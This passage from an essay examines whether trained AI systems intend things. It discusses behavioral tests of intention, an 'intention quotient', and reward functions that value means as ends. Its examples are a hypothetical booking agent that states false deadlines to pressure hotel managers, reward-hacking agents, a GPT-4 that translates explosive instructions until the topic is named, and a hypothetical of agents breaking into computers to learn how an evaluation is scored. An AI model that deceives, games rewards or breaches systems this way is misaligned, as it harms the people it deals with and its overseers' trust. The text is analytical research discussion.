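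They prove that the behavioral test and the inequality agree under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it adopts a policy that does at least as well as any other, no matter how anyone changes its surroundings. The second is that it chooses a policy over the alternative only if that policy does *strictly* better.

Suppose we guarantee the manager's false belief and the booking system still states the false deadline. Its policy has not changed, so by the test it does not intend to create the belief, although the belief counts as a means under the inequality. The system is still optimal, because repeating the falsehood gets a booking with probability 0.9 and no other policy does better. But the second assumption fails, because the system keeps stating the falsehood even though honesty would now do equally well.

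If the developers deducted 0.01 for every falsehood, stating the false deadline would score 0.89 and honesty 0.9 once the belief was guaranteed. A system that still stated the deadline would be violating the first assumption instead. The original training, however, did not penalize falsehoods, so a negative result could mean either that the deadline is a stock phrase or that the system does aim at the false belief but has never had a reason to drop a falsehood it doesn't need. Adding a small penalty would help distinguish these possibilities, as long as the system has a chance to learn about it.

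An older result from a video game is easier to interpret. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that an agent trained with the coin always at the far right kept running to the right when they moved the coin elsewhere. Ward and colleagues say it did so even when the coin was directly in front of it, and infer that it did not intend to get the coin. A tie cannot explain this, because an agent that ignores the coin gives up the reward. The agent had learned to run right, which was the means, without learning to pursue the coin, which was the end. Agents trained with coins in varied positions went for the coin wherever it was.

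Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told the model to get a user to say "banana" and added that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". The model hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. After the user said "monkey", it moved on to getting "banana", as expected if "monkey" was its means. In a simpler version without the "monkey" condition, the model stopped steering the conversation when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple.

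In another conversation, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test shows that GPT-4 had been translating in order to teach him to make explosives, which is hard to believe. Ward and colleagues suggest two other interpretations. The model may not have recognized what the text was about until the user named C-4, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

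On either interpretation, the added sentence gave the model information as well as guaranteeing an outcome. This is hard to avoid when the only way to change a model's situation is to tell it something. Likewise, telling the booking system that the manager already believes in a false deadline might also suggest that somebody is checking for falsehoods, and the system might become honest for that reason.

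### The intention quotient

A different approach compares an agent with the best and worst it could have done. In a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, defines an *intention quotient* for policies in a probabilistic model of the agent's surroundings:

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P is the probability that the agent's policy will produce a given result, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any allowed policy could achieve. A quotient near 1 means the agent is doing almost everything it could to bring about the result. The denominator, which Cano Córdoba calls *agency*, measures how much difference the agent could make. When agency is small, even a high quotient is weak evidence of intention.

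His example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a wet road after a parked truck hides her from view. In the original scenario, the car's quotient for hitting her was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18 because it could have done little to change the outcome. He then varied the conditions, for example by making the road less slippery or removing the truck, to see what the same policy would do with more control.

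He compared three driving policies. The quotient was 0.86 for a car that hit the pedestrian when it had the opportunity, 0.53 for a reckless car that ignored her, and 0.14 for a cautious one. He set thresholds of 0.75 for evidence of intention and 0.25 for evidence of its absence, so the result for the reckless car was still inconclusive after 100 sequences. He had written all three policies by hand to behave this way, so the scores illustrate the calculation but are not evidence of what trained cars intend. To apply the method to a neural network, someone would first have to translate the network's behavior into a policy in the model.

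The quotient also fails to distinguish means from side effects. If the booking system's only alternative is an honest request, stating a false deadline maximizes the probability of both the manager's false belief and her missed train, so both get a quotient of 1. The children's deaths would also get a quotient of 1 if the tactical bomber's only alternative were to stay at home. If the manager already believes in the deadline whatever the system writes, P_max and P_min are equal and the quotient is undefined, yet this is the case in which Ward and colleagues' test is most informative. The quotient is better suited to showing whether an agent tried hard to avoid a result than to identifying what it acted for.

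### When developers reward the means

So far the reward has been for bookings, and the false belief has mattered only because it led to them. Developers can also reward a means directly, often without realizing it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can turn out with an example of only three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. From there it can reach an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1, and then a goal state, which gives a large reward, before returning to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

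Suppose the booking system waits 100 steps on average for a client, spends one step hurrying a manager for a reward of −1, and then gets a booking for a reward of 100. Each cycle takes about 102 steps and yields a total reward of 99, or roughly 0.97 per step. Keeping a manager in a hurry forever would yield −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the developers mistakenly give the system 5 for having a manager in a hurry, instead of deducting 1. Completing the cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but keeping a manager in a hurry earns 5 at every step. The policy with the highest reward is to keep hurrying her and never make a booking. The theorem in Marklund and colleagues generalizes this. In their example, when the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again, even slightly confusing the value of a means with the value of an end leads to the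 worst result.

This confusion arises easily when developers learn a reward function from people's judgments. In a common method, people compare short clips of an agent's behavior, and a program searches for a reward function that explains their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clips, but they also think about what will happen next. Someone who expects a hurried manager to accept will prefer the clip that ends with a hurried manager, and the learned reward function will assign value to hurried managers in themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose partly by what they expect to follow, and compare enough single-step clips, the learned reward will match the value they anticipate, apart from a constant.

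They cite an example from the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to use a ladder to get to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often start by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then gradually build up to longer periods. A system rewarded for each brief success might keep its patients at that stage indefinitely, especially since a cured patient would bring it no more reward. The theorem does not cover a case this complicated, and a responsible provider would probably notice and correct the problem, but the replacement reward might have the same fault.

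If a system of this kind intends anything, the former means is now its end. It would still hurry managers if bookings were guaranteed, but if managers were certain to be hurried whatever it did, every other policy would do just as well. The change makes little difference under the doctrine of double effect, which already treats both means and ends as intended. But the company can no longer argue that the pressure on managers serves its clients, because the system has stopped making bookings.

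### Whether such systems intend anything

One reason to ascribe intentions to trained systems is that other useful concepts depend on them. Traditional definitions of lying, for example, include an intention to deceive. Ward and colleagues point out that researchers who want to avoid the word "intention" write that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, without making clear what this means. A testable definition of intention gives such statements a definite meaning.

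Another reason is that intentions help predict what an agent will do next, as they did with the terror bomber. Suppose some AI agents break into another company's computers during an evaluation. If they did it to find out how the evaluation is scored, they may try something similar in another evaluation whose scoring they do not understand, which we could not infer from a list of their actions alone.

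The main doubt is that the behavioral test is too easy to pass. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold. If someone guarantees that the room will be warm, the thermostat leaves the heating off, so by this test it intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioral definition covers a very broad range of systems, but reply that the definition is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. They argue that GPT-4 came close enough because it adapted to many kinds of task. They also admit that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model of their surroundings in the way the definition assumes.

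Aquinas would probably compare both the thermostat and the booking system to the archer's arrow. Anscombe's question "Why?" is harder to apply. A language model, unlike a thermostat, can answer it, and might explain that managers respond faster to a deadline. But Denise could give the same answer as a guess. The model was trained on many explanations of why people mention deadlines, so it could produce a plausible one whether or not it describes how the model chose its words. The written reasoning in the "banana" conversation is somewhat better evidence, because the model wrote down the step before taking it. But the researchers had instructed the model to reason toward the goal and had told it that "monkey" must come first.

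Much of this disagreement is about how much the word "intention" should cover. Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, and distinguish it from an intentional mental state. In their sense, saying that the booking system intends the false belief means that producing the belief explains why the system prefers the false deadline to honesty. A system can have such an intention without having experiences or understanding why deception is wrong. Identifying the intention is useful to an engineer, but having it isn't enough to make the system blameworthy.

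### Judging the false deadline without settling the question

We can often judge the step without deciding whether the system intended it. The manager accepted because of something false, and the company could have asked her honestly. Both facts hold whether the system meant her to believe the falsehood or was repeating a stock phrase. Scanlon would say the same about people, since he denies that an agent's intention is what makes such an act wrong.

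Cano Córdoba makes a similar point about a car that misreads 30 on speed limit signs as 80. Its goal is to drive at the limit, but it speeds through every 30 zone as reliably as a car designed to do so. The two cars are "functionally equivalent" to other people on the road, and he thinks a method that treats them alike is still useful for holding someone to account. Starace and colleagues also propose regulating research on deceptive AI by how much harm a deceptive technique could do, not by what the researchers intend. Their proposal is about people's intentions, but the same approach could apply to an AI system's intentions.

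Intention matters more when developers try to correct the system. Suppose they block every message that mentions a deadline. If the deadline was only a stock phrase, this may solve the problem. If the system mentioned deadlines to make managers hurry, it may start inventing rival clients instead. Before relying on the correction, the developers should check what the system does when it can't mention deadlines.

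Intent may also matter when the system says only what is true. Suppose it tells a manager, accurately, that the client is considering other hotels, and she wrongly concludes that she must answer today. An honest negotiator might say the same and even foresee the mistake. The statement seems to be manipulation if the system includes it to cause her mistake, and ordinary information if not. The developers could investigate by checking whether the system omits the statement when managers are already in a hurry. They could also avoid the question by requiring the system to correct any misunderstanding it can foresee.

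The developers and the company have intentions of their own. If they rewarded bookings and never read the messages, they may be to blame in the same way as Denise's manager. If they read the messages, see that the deadlines are false and keep the system running because bookings are up, the false deadlines become a means they have chosen, whether or not the machine intends them too.
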